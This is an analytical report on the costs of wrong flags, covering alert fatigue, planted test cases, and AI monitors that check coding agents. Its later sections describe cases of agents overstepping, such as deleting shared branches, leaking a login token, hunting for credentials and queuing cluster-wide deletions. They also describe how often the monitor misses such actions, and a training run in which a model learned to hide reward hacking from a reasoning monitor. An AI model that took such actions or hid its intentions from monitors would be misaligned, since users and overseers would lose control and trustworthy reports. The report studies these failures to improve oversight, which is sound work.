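1. Choose other work that the same people do and that leaves a record of times, such as emergency calls or routine applications.
2. Measure how much slower that work gets when there are more flags, keeping the season and the number of staff the same.
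3. Multiply the extra delay per case by the number of cases it affects.
4. Check whether outcomes get worse too, for example through fewer arrests or larger losses.
5. Divide the totals by the number of flags.

The second step is the hardest, because flags and other work often increase together. Introducing the system in some offices before others, as Chicago did, gives a fair comparison. On randomly chosen days, a manager could also hold back flags that can safely wait, then check whether the other work speeds up.

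A Chicago district had about 73 of the most urgent calls a day and, once it had the system, about six alerts a day. If each extra alert delays the average arrival by eight seconds, it adds about ten minutes to callers' combined wait. The rollout comparison gives a higher figure, about 20 minutes per alert. On the same assumptions, the 9% fall in arrests is roughly one lost arrest per 30 alerts.

These estimates are rough because they combine the published percentages with averages from the draft and treat all urgent calls as unrelated to gunfire. They also leave out medical harm. Police took about a minute longer to reach medical emergencies, and the draft cites a study that found a one-minute delay raised deaths by 8% to 17%. But a late police officer delays treatment only when an ambulance crew has to wait for protection, and nobody measured deaths in Chicago.

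An alternative is to multiply the time spent on each flag by the responders' wages, but this is right only if the city hires enough extra officers to prevent the delays. About three officers spent 20 minutes on each alert, or a little over an hour of officers' time in total. Without extra hiring, those officers would have been on duty and paid anyway, so the loss is whatever else they would have done. Adding their wages to the value of the lost arrests would count the same loss twice.

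### Why a few extra flags can cause long delays

The alerts took up less than 3% of officers' hours in an average Chicago district, which seems too little to slow dispatch by 22%. Part of the explanation may be that delays grow very quickly when staff are already busy. Suppose a team can handle 100 cases in an eight-hour day. Cases arrive at random, some take much longer than others, and the team deals with them in order. A standard formula from queueing theory gives these averages:

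| Cases arriving per day | Average time from arrival to completion | Total time added to all cases by one more case a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 80 | 24 minutes | 2 hours |
| 90 | 48 minutes | 9 hours |
| 95 | 1.6 hours | 40 hours |

An extra flag adds 120 times as much waiting at 95 cases a day as it does at 50, so the delay a flag causes depends on how busy the office is. A system that causes almost no delay when piloted in a quiet office can cause serious delays in a busy one.

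The queue grows as long as more than 100 cases arrive each day, and the organisation can estimate the delay from its backlog. Suppose a fraud team closes 1,000 reports a week and just keeps up. If a lower threshold for flagging adds 100 reports a week, 2,600 reports will be waiting after 26 weeks, and a new one will wait 2.6 weeks before anyone reads it.

If 50 of the original 1,000 weekly reports are real frauds, the team will have started work on 1,300 frauds late, by an average of 1.3 weeks. If each fraud costs victims another £200 for every week it continues, the delays will have cost them £338,000, or £130 for each extra report. The cost keeps rising until the team hires more staff or raises the threshold again. The extra reports may also have uncovered some frauds, and the savings from those should be subtracted from the cost.

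Average delays can mislead in two situations. The first is when the team reads the strongest reports first, because extra weak reports then hardly delay the serious cases and most of the added delay falls on less serious ones. In Chicago, the draft found no fall in arrests after gun-related calls, only after other calls. The second is when there is a deadline, such as the 90 days after which platforms could delete evidence. A report that waits 80 days may still lead to an arrest, while one that waits 100 days may be useless, so the organisation should count how many cases miss the deadline as well as how long they wait.

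## Measuring how reviewers' attention falls as flags accumulate

An organisation with enough staff to read every flag can still review them poorly, because people who see many harmless flags may stop examining them properly. This alert fatigue has at least three possible causes. People miss things more often when those things are rare. Approving or dismissing cases becomes a habit with repetition. Reviewers may also distrust a system that is often wrong and give its flags less weight. Knowing the cause helps because a reviewer who has fallen into a habit may recover after a break, while one who distrusts the system will return to the same bad flags.

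### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before running many commands. In auto mode, a classifier checks the commands instead and blocks those it labels dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the two modes.

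A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one routine permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated check. Its published totals imply the following breakdown:

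| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the check blocked 89%. Using both would have blocked only six more commands than the check alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue during the session seems to explain the drop, but it accounts for few of the misses, because testers were already missing most dangerous commands early on. If they had kept up their early rate, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, and more than 870 would still have got through.

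The 17% and the 5% also come from different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when that command appeared. Testers who click quickly probably get through more prompts, so the late group may already have contained more careless people.

The testers worked in a test environment and had no stake in the code. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that motivation helps people find rare targets, so developers protecting their own work would probably do better. How much better is unclear. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it made the default for many customers a week after publishing the results. The 89% covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked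 every command would have scored 100%.

Still, these limits would need to have a very large effect to close the gap between 14% and 89%. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. This supports the experiment's result, though users choose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work.

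### Prompts, plans and switched-off alerts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But a high approval rate is weak evidence of such fatigue, because a careful user would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all were harmless.

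Plans are a more informative comparison. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a task, which suggests that people still read what is rare and substantial. Part of the difference probably has nothing to do with attention, since a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach. The 39% also doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch. But it is a reason to ask reviewers for one considered decision instead of thirty small ones where the work allows it.

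Many users have also stopped seeing some of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Approval rates don't include these skipped prompts, so an organisation that wants to measure attention should count the alerts its staff have switched off as well as those they dismiss.

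Who is hurt by a reviewer's inattention depends on which answer is easier to give. In Claude Code, approving is easier, so a tired user lets a dangerous action through. Where a reviewer needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flag, as was the case for Allegheny County's highest scores, a tired reviewer is more likely to confirm a wrong flag.

### Rare targets in laboratory searches

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds, and let half the participants correct their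 previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed without corrections | Missed with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools before making corrections, so they caught well over half of their own mistakes. An undo button is therefore worth having wherever reviewers work fast. It will probably help less where they spend ten minutes on a file, since a wrong decision there is less likely to be a slip of the finger.

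Other researchers explain the misses differently. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before reporting one, so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. Rarity had no consistent effect on people's ability to tell targets from other things.

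This means that rarity by itself should make reviewers more likely to clear people under suspicion, whether they are innocent or guilty. The size of the effect is uncertain. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias. Most of the experiments also included targets in 2% to 5% of trials, while real cases can be much rarer.

The evidence on professionals conflicts too. Fleck and Mitroff cite a study in which the rarity of a disease had no significant effect on how accurately readers of medical images detected it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite later work in which both radiologists and airport screeners missed more targets when targets were rare.

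A reviewer who is good at finding common offences can also miss unusual ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-security game spotted 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By the same logic, a fraud team that sees identity theft every day may overlook a scheme it meets once a year.

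### Repeated reminders in clinics

Medical-records software reminds clinicians to offer vaccines and tests, and warns them if a new prescription could clash with another drug or an allergy. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.6 million of these alerts, sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York over three and a half years. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

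Clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, which would reduce a 20% acceptance rate to 14%. Acceptance also fell by about 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients and visits made no difference.

If exposure alone makes people less responsive, they should respond often to a new reminder at first and less often over time. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and saw this pattern in only one, for flu vaccination. They think responses to that reminder fell because patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But they also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too few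 to show whether exposure alone reduces responses, and clinicians who already got thousands of alerts a year may have formed their habits before the new ones arrived.

Rejecting a reminder isn't necessarily a mistake. A doctor who had a good reason to decline a test in March will probably decline it again in June, and after overriding a reminder, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats. The study therefore measures how willing clinicians were to act on reminders, whereas Anthropic's experiment could measure how often people were wrong because the right answer was known.

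### Security analysts and false alarms

When reviewers pay less attention to flags, it is hard to tell whether they distrust the system or are responding to the rarity of real cases. Precision is the share of flags that are real cases, so when it falls, the system looks less reliable and real cases become rarer in the reviewer's queue.

*Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes an experiment in which 51 people each judged 50 simulated security alerts about "impossible travel", such as one account logging in from two distant cities within half an hour. Half the alerts were false for one group and 86% for the other. On average, the groups judged 75% and 76% of the alerts correctly.

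This is some evidence against a strong effect of distrust, but overall accuracy is a blunt measure, because someone in the second group who dismissed every alert would have scored 86%. The typical participant also finished in about 16 minutes, so distrust had little time to build up.

The experiment also shows why the share of passed-on alerts that are genuine is a poor measure of attention. Suppose every participant correctly judged 75% of the real alerts and 75% of the false ones. About three-quarters of the alerts passed on by the first group would be genuine, compared with only about a third in the second, even though both groups were equally careful and skilled.

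In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019), Roden suggests, partly from his own experience as an analyst, that analysts grow comfortable with many false alarms because these teach them what normal activity looks like. This is plausible when 86% of alerts are false, but real security teams can face much worse. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues found that only about 0.01% of alerts at a working security centre were linked to true attacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) puts the volume there at 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, which implies about two to 13 a day linked to true attacks.

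*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts cope by skimming for alerts marked severe and by writing rules that suppress whole categories. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that such exclusions accumulate and persist, so one bad month of false alarms can leave a permanent blind spot. But the evidence that repeated false alarms worsen analysts' decisions comes largely from interviews with analysts.

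Asking staff how tired they are of alerts can give misleading results. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A questionnaire could therefore show the least fatigue where people ignore the alerts altogether. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* describes hospital staff ignoring alarms that could have indicated a patient was getting worse.

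### Planting cases with known answers

To measure reviewers' attention directly, an organisation needs cases whose answers it already knows. Many countries require airports to test their screeners with such cases. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag, and displays a message saying it was fictitious as soon as the screener spots it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

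An office that reviews flags could do something similar, intercepting each planted case before anyone acts on it, as in the test with unlabelled cases:

1. Write a set of planted cases, some with real wrongdoing and some harmless, that look like ordinary flags.
2. Insert them at random points in each reviewer's day, so that the late ones are no harder than the early ones.
3. Record each decision, the time it took, and how many flags the reviewer had handled since the last break.
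4. Compare early and late results, separately for the real and the harmless cases.

Researchers can tell what kind of decline is taking place by tracking how often reviewers confirm flags on harmless cases. If reviewers confirm fewer real cases and fewer harmless ones late in the day, they have become more reluctant to confirm anything. If they confirm fewer real cases but more harmless ones, they have become worse at telling the two apart, and more innocent people have flags against them confirmed.

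Suppose ten reviewers each handle 100 flags a day, and each gets one planted real case and one planted harmless case a day. Half of the real cases come early in the day and half late. If reviewers catch 80% of the early cases and 70% of the late ones, reliably detecting that drop takes about 290 real cases of each kind, or 58 working days. A drop as steep as the one Anthropic found, from 17% to 5%, would take about four weeks to detect.

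The office can then look for the cause by changing one thing at a time for a random half of its reviewers.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Sign that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Plant more real cases | Reviewers catch a larger share of them |
| Repetition | Add breaks | Late results move closer to early ones |
| Distrust | Hide which system raised the flag | Reviewers catch more of the real cases from unreliable systems |

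Planting cases also changes the performance it is meant to measure. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 32 people searched for rare letters, and their success rate on the ordinary trials rose from 68% to 76% when the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that all contained a target. The improvement seems to come mainly from targets feeling more common. So reviewers may do somewhat better when cases are planted, though planting one or two in a hundred should have a much smaller effect.

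This benefit of continuing to plant cases is narrow. When researchers planted only one of the two letters people were searching for, people got no better at finding the other. A team that trains on planted fake payslips may improve only at spotting fake payslips. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not detect more cancers than having two people read each scan.

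More planting could also hurt innocent people. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment by Wolfe in which bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare targets but also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their letters were easy to tell apart, which honest and dishonest benefit claims are not.

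### Limits on planting cases about real people

Planted cases should concern invented people or come from disguised closed cases, because a false suspicion of fraud in a real claimant's file could stay there for years, reach another agency, or end up in the data that trains the next model. Airports can safely add an image of a gun to the scan of a real traveller's bag because the image is gone within moments.

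Invented people can test only the part of a review done on paper, because a reviewer who phones them or looks them up in another database will soon find that they don't exist. The office also has to keep planted cases out of its statistics and shared databases, and be able to withdraw any that a reviewer has forwarded to a colleague. The principal in Baltimore County acted on a gun alert that the reviewers had already cancelled. Where a mistake like that could send armed police to someone, planted alerts should be used only in training.

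Reviewers should know that some of their cases are planted, but not which ones. Managers should score the harmless cases as strictly as the harmful ones, so that reviewers gain nothing by confirming every doubtful flag.

Each planted case also takes time away from real ones, so an office already near capacity could test for a few weeks at a time or clear its backlog first.

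## Counting the costs when one AI flags another

An AI agent can take hundreds of actions in one session, so many developers have a second model check them, and people review a limited number of its flags. Developers choose a monitor they have good reason to trust, often one that is older or less capable than the agent. This usually works because judging one action is easier than doing the whole job, but a weaker monitor will sometimes misread work that the agent got right.

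Some monitors only send records to a person while the agent keeps working, so a wrong flag takes a few minutes of the reviewer's time. Other monitors block the action before it runs, which means a wrong flag also interrupts someone's work.

### Anthropic's two-stage check

In March 2026, Anthropic explained how it had built the automated check in its coding agent, Claude Code. The check works as follows:

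1. The software allows actions that can do little damage, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder.
2. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer on everything else. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags an action, the same model looks again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the reasoned check also finds the action dangerous, the software blocks it and tells the agent why.

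Anthropic tested the filter alone and the full process on three sets of actions:

| | Fast filter alone | Filter, then reasoned check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overstepping actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 invented ones) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent oversteps when it does something dangerous that the user never authorised. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and it tried to delete the copies on a shared server.

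The 17% is about nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could be between roughly 9% and 30%. The 17% may also be too low because the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, which leaves out any overstepping that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

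The check reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to win approval, and removes tool results because an attacker could plant instructions in them. Without these, an innocent agent can't show that it did nothing wrong. If an agent cancels a job numbered abc123, the check can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

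Anthropic had evidence for judging an agent's actions without hearing its explanations, whereas denying a hearing to a family whose child benefit is about to stop is much harder to justify. The check did worse on the overstepping actions when Anthropic included the agent's explanations and tool results. When Anthropic removed the user's messages along with the explanations and tool results, the check missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. So the best evidence in an agent's favour is usually what its user asked for.

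### A retry or a lost night's work

A blocked agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and brings in a person, or ends the run if the agent is unattended.

Suppose an agent takes 200 harmless actions that go through the check. With a 0.4% chance of a wrong block each time, and errors that fall independently, the chance of at least one wrong block is:

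1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

Wrong blocks are tolerable if each one leads to a single retry, because the user loses perhaps half a minute and may never notice. If the first block ended the job, more than half of all such jobs would fail for no good reason.

Longer jobs would be even more likely to run into a wrong block. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. If a run like that involved 1,000 checked actions, the chance of at least one wrong block would be 98%. An agent that had to stop at the first wrong block would get through about 250 actions on average.

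In practice, wrong blocks cluster, so they can trigger Anthropic's limits, which independent errors would hardly ever do. By default, the check treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted. If a company keeps its files on a server that hasn't been marked as trusted, an agent could try three harmless ways of uploading a report and have all three blocked. If errors were independent, 20 wrong blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, and the chance of any given three harmless actions in a row all being blocked would be about 1 in 16 million.

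Users with unusual systems therefore probably get more than their share of mistaken blocks, like airline passengers who share a name with someone on a watch list. They can reduce the number by listing their company's servers and services in the check's settings, but only if someone knows that the option exists.

The main argument against retries is that they give a dangerous agent more chances. If the check misses 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries three times has a 43% chance of getting one through. The real figure is probably lower, since a check that catches an action once will often catch a variation on it. But the risk is still a good reason not to rely on retries for actions that nobody can undo. In August, Anthropic described a category of actions that the check should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who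 wants to take one of these actions has to run it personally or leave auto mode.

A developer can also make a shutdown less harmful. If the software saves the agent's progress before ending an unattended run, a person can review the block later and let the agent continue. Some flags don't require an interruption. When one agent delegates part of a job to another and a check flags what the helper did, Anthropic's software still passes on the results with a warning attached.

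### How many blocks are right

Even with a 0.4% false positive rate, most blocks will be wrong if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million checked actions, 100 are dangerous and 999,900 are harmless. The full process then gives:

- dangerous actions blocked: 100 × 0.83 = 83
- harmless actions blocked: 999,900 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000
- precision: 83 / 4,083 ≈ 2%

The fast filter alone would block 93 dangerous actions and about 85,000 harmless ones, for a precision of about 0.1%. Adding the reasoned check prevents 81,000 wrong blocks but lets through ten more dangerous actions.

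A precision of 2% means about 48 wrong blocks for each right one. If each wrong block leads to a 30-second retry, users lose 24 minutes for every dangerous action stopped. If each one ended a job and lost an hour of work, they would lose 48 hours. One agent at Anthropic tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 units of its computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Stopping that would justify losing 48 hours of work. But many dangerous actions put much less at risk, such as a few files that someone can restore from a backup.

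The base rate in this example is invented. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 17% of blocks would be correct. A company can estimate the share of correct blocks in its own work by having someone examine a random sample of blocks.

A company can't tell from the number of blocks whether they were right. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 included a block, and treats this as evidence that the check is useful. But if the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions, about 10% of sessions with around 26 checked actions would include a block even if no action was dangerous.

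Vorwerck also quotes a Gusto engineer, Chad Kunsman, who said that when the check stopped his agent, the agent had drifted from what he had asked for and the explanation made sense. This supports the check, but it is one customer's experience in an article by the company that makes the product.

### What users, reviewers and developers pay

When a check wrongly blocks an agent, users lose time and sometimes work. The lost time is easy to measure from the logs, but some of the harm is hidden. Anthropic says that a blocked agent usually finds another path, and that path may be slower or leave part of the task undone. A user who sees only the finished work may not know that it would have been better without the block. A developer could measure this hidden harm by giving agents the same harmless tasks with and without the check, then comparing how many they complete and how good the results are.

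Reviewers lose attention as well as time. Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer built his own version, in which a small model approved about 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person on Slack. At that rate, the reviewer would get 20 messages in a session with 200 actions. In the same session, Anthropic's process would wrongly block about one action, and the agent would usually deal with the block itself.

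When the limits bring in a person, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. The user, who hasn't been following the task, then faces the same stream of prompts that led most of the 1,053 testers to approve a dangerous command. Showing her the blocked actions together, with the reasons, would help because she could make one decision about all of them.

Developers pay to run the monitor. The reasoned check is the expensive part, so Anthropic uses it only on actions that the filter flags, which include 8.5% of harmless actions. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging customers on its individual and team plans for the check's extra computing and now covers that cost itself. Other customers still paid for it at the time, though Anthropic planned to change this.

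A developer also has a commercial reason to avoid wrong blocks, because annoyed customers can switch the check off or buy a different agent. Benefit claimants can't go elsewhere, so a welfare agency can wrongly flag thousands of them without losing business. Commercial pressure could also lead a developer to tolerate too many misses, especially if they harm people other than its customers.

### When a flag on an agent falls on its user

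An agent usually works with its user's login and permissions, so its mistakes can look like the user's. Anthropic keeps a log of such incidents. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token for the code-sharing site GitHub to an internal computing cluster. In another example based on the log, an agent hit a login error and began searching files for other credentials to use.

Insider-threat software would flag that search and attribute it to the employee, who may have asked only for a bug fix. Before referring her to the security team, an analyst should check whether she or her agent ran the command, which is possible only if the logs distinguish between them. Employers that let staff use agents should therefore give the agents their own identities in the logs. That would also make it harder for an employee who steals files to blame her agent.

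The company that provides the agent may investigate the user too. When Anthropic studied sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it had a model grade each one on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. Without the second grade, a provider could unfairly treat a person whose agent deleted a database unprompted like a person who told it to.

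Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers post-release monitoring and account enforcement under one heading. Enforcement is necessary because some users direct agents to cause harm. But a user who wrongly loses an account can lose access to ongoing work, and if her job depends on the agent, the harm starts to resemble having a bank account frozen.

Some users accept responsibility for whatever their agents do. Kunsman still approves each step by hand when his agent works on Gusto's live systems, because "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens". Taking responsibility is reasonable for a professional who chose the mode and can watch the work, but it is less reasonable to hold a customer responsible for what an agent did overnight after the provider told her that an automated check would block dangerous actions.

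### Penalising what a monitor reads

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of misbehaviour. For example, a model that has to make a program pass a set of tests may write that it will alter the tests. Altering them would be reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. A developer who finds such a sentence in the reasoning may be tempted to penalise it in training.

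Google reported on a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's report. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

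If a monitor caught every shortcut the model mentions and no others, its recall would fall from about 89% to 64%. If the number of shortcuts also rose from 100 to 126, the same 26% increase as in the signs of them, the monitor's flags would fall from 89 to 80. A manager who looked only at the flags would think the model was improving.

This was one small run, but in a similar Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

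OpenAI had a similar accident with a less worrying outcome. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company had graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during training. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well monitors could use the reasoning, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy against such grading because it expects that enough pressure would eventually make the reasoning less informative.

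The two results are compatible if the damage depends on the strength of the penalty and on the model. Cheng says that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning, so they may also learn more easily to leave things out. Developers can't tell from either accident how much pressure is safe.

The harm comes when a developer penalizes an agent for flagged reasoning, because the agent may learn to hide its intentions, much as employees stop confiding in a manager who reports to the security team. A developer can still use the flag to block an action, or to find and fix the task that rewarded the shortcut. Anthropic's check avoids part of the problem because it never reads the agent's reasoning. A separate monitor can read that reasoning for warnings, and the check can still stop an agent that hides its intentions if it tries something dangerous.

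### Whether a flag can harm the model

If AI models have interests of their own, a wrong flag might also harm the model. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims examined this possibility in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025). *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) explains their concern that many practices that make AI safer would be ethically troubling if the models had interests. Safety tests, for instance, often deceive a model about its situation. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown among the possible harms that earlier work on AI welfare identified, and notes that all four are standard oversight tools.

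On the opposing view, current models have no experiences or interests, so blocking a model harms it no more than a spam filter harms an email. Models learn to write from human text, which is full of people objecting to being watched, so a model may write that it dislikes monitoring without disliking it. If this view is right, anything a developer spends on the model's welfare would be better spent on users.

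No accepted test can show whether a blocked AI agent suffers. Supporters of AI welfare mostly argue from a realistic possibility that AI systems could be conscious, which is a much weaker claim. That possibility may justify research and some precautions that take little money or effort, but it doesn't provide a figure to compare with a user's lost hour. An organisation can reasonably enter zero for harm to the model in its main estimate, as long as it says that this is an assumption.

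Reducing wrong flags would reduce only the harm from wrong blocks, shutdowns and any retraining that follows. If surveillance itself harms a model, that harm would remain, because it comes from checking all of the model's actions, including the 99.6% of harmless ones that the check allows.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that due process and a balancing of rights could reconcile AI rights with safety. Its approach would be demanding if every blocked command needed a hearing. But when a command is blocked, Anthropic's agents already get a reason and another chance, because this helps users finish their work. Saving an agent's progress before a shutdown also helps users. A developer can adopt these measures without deciding whether models have interests.

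Safety could also suffer if models come to regard monitoring as a harm. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* notes that an agent with this view might want to protect other agents from monitoring or shutdown, which would be a serious problem if that agent were the monitor. No one has established such a link in current models, and the paper also suggests that concern for other agents could improve safety by helping agents cooperate. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* argues that developers should study welfare-like states for safety reasons even while the question of consciousness remains open.

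### What carries over from the human cases

The burden on users and reviewers is almost the same as when an AI flags a person, but most of the harms that made some human cases so serious don't apply to a flagged agent. It doesn't need an income to pay rent, and it has no neighbours who might see the police arrive. It also won't remember a block in its next session unless someone stores a record of it, while a shopper searched by staff may avoid the shop for years.

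Errors in a widely used monitor spread faster than most human errors. If an update to Anthropic's check doubled its rate of wrong blocks to 0.8%, the chance of at least one wrong block in a 200-action session would rise from 55% to 80% for everyone who received the update. A correction could reach them just as quickly. HMRC, by contrast, needed months to work through the families whose payments it had stopped.

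Wrong flags on agents are also easier to study. A developer can copy the agent's files into an isolated environment, run the blocked action there and see what it would have done. An agency that stops a benefit claimant's payments can't find out what would have happened if it had kept paying her. But a replay shows only the effects of an action. If a command would have deleted 40 files, someone still has to ask the user whether she wanted them deleted.

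## Setting the threshold and the review budget

An organisation that has estimated the harm of a wrong flag can use it to decide how suspicious a case must look before the system flags it. The calculation needs five quantities:

- p, the probability that the case is real
- B, the benefit of finding a real case, such as the money it saves
- H, the harm to an innocent person who gets flagged
- R, the cost of reviewing one case
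- K, the crowding cost of that review

A flag has a probability p of producing the benefit B and a probability 1 − p of causing the harm H. The organisation bears R and K either way. A flag is therefore worthwhile when:

pB ≥ (1 − p)H + R + K

Adding pH to both sides gives p(B + H) ≥ H + R + K, and dividing by B + H gives the threshold:

p ≥ (H + R + K) / (B + H)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses a common, simpler version of this rule for security alerts, with R and K set to zero. The threshold is then the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If flags were harmless, this threshold would be zero and the organisation would flag everyone. With R and K included, the organisation would flag only the cases worth a reviewer's time.

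### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that reviewers confirm every real case and clear every innocent person. If they confirm only 90% of real cases, B shrinks by a tenth. If they also wrongly confirm 15% of innocent people, and each wrong confirmation causes a further £2,000 of harm, H rises by £300. If B starts at £5,000 and H at £300, with R at £50 and K at zero, these two changes raise the threshold from 6.6% to 12.7%.

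It also assumes that people who broke the rules suffer no more than they deserve. But most overpaid child benefit goes to families who haven't reported a change in their circumstances, according to the National Audit Office, and some of them will have made an honest mistake. If being flagged harms such a family more than they deserve, the organisation should subtract the excess from B.

The score has to be an accurate probability, so that about 20% of the cases scored at 20% are real. Amsterdam's welfare model failed this test. The organisation should also set the threshold on cases it didn't use to train the model. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of detectors for AI agents that leak information, found that a threshold set on the training cases did not work on new ones.

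Finally, the rule treats K as fixed, but K grows with the number of flags, so an organisation that changes its threshold has to estimate K again. The rule also counts a pound saved by the government as equal to a pound of harm to a family, while many people would give more weight to a pound lost by a poor family.

### The child benefit figures

HMRC estimates that the first rollout of its travel match saved £60 million. It had found 9,010 claims ineligible by April 2026, so B is about £6,660 per ineligible claim. The table assumes that a review costs £50 and displaces no other work.

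| Harm to an eligible family (H) | Threshold with B at £6,660 | Threshold with B at £2,340 |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0.8% | 2.1% |
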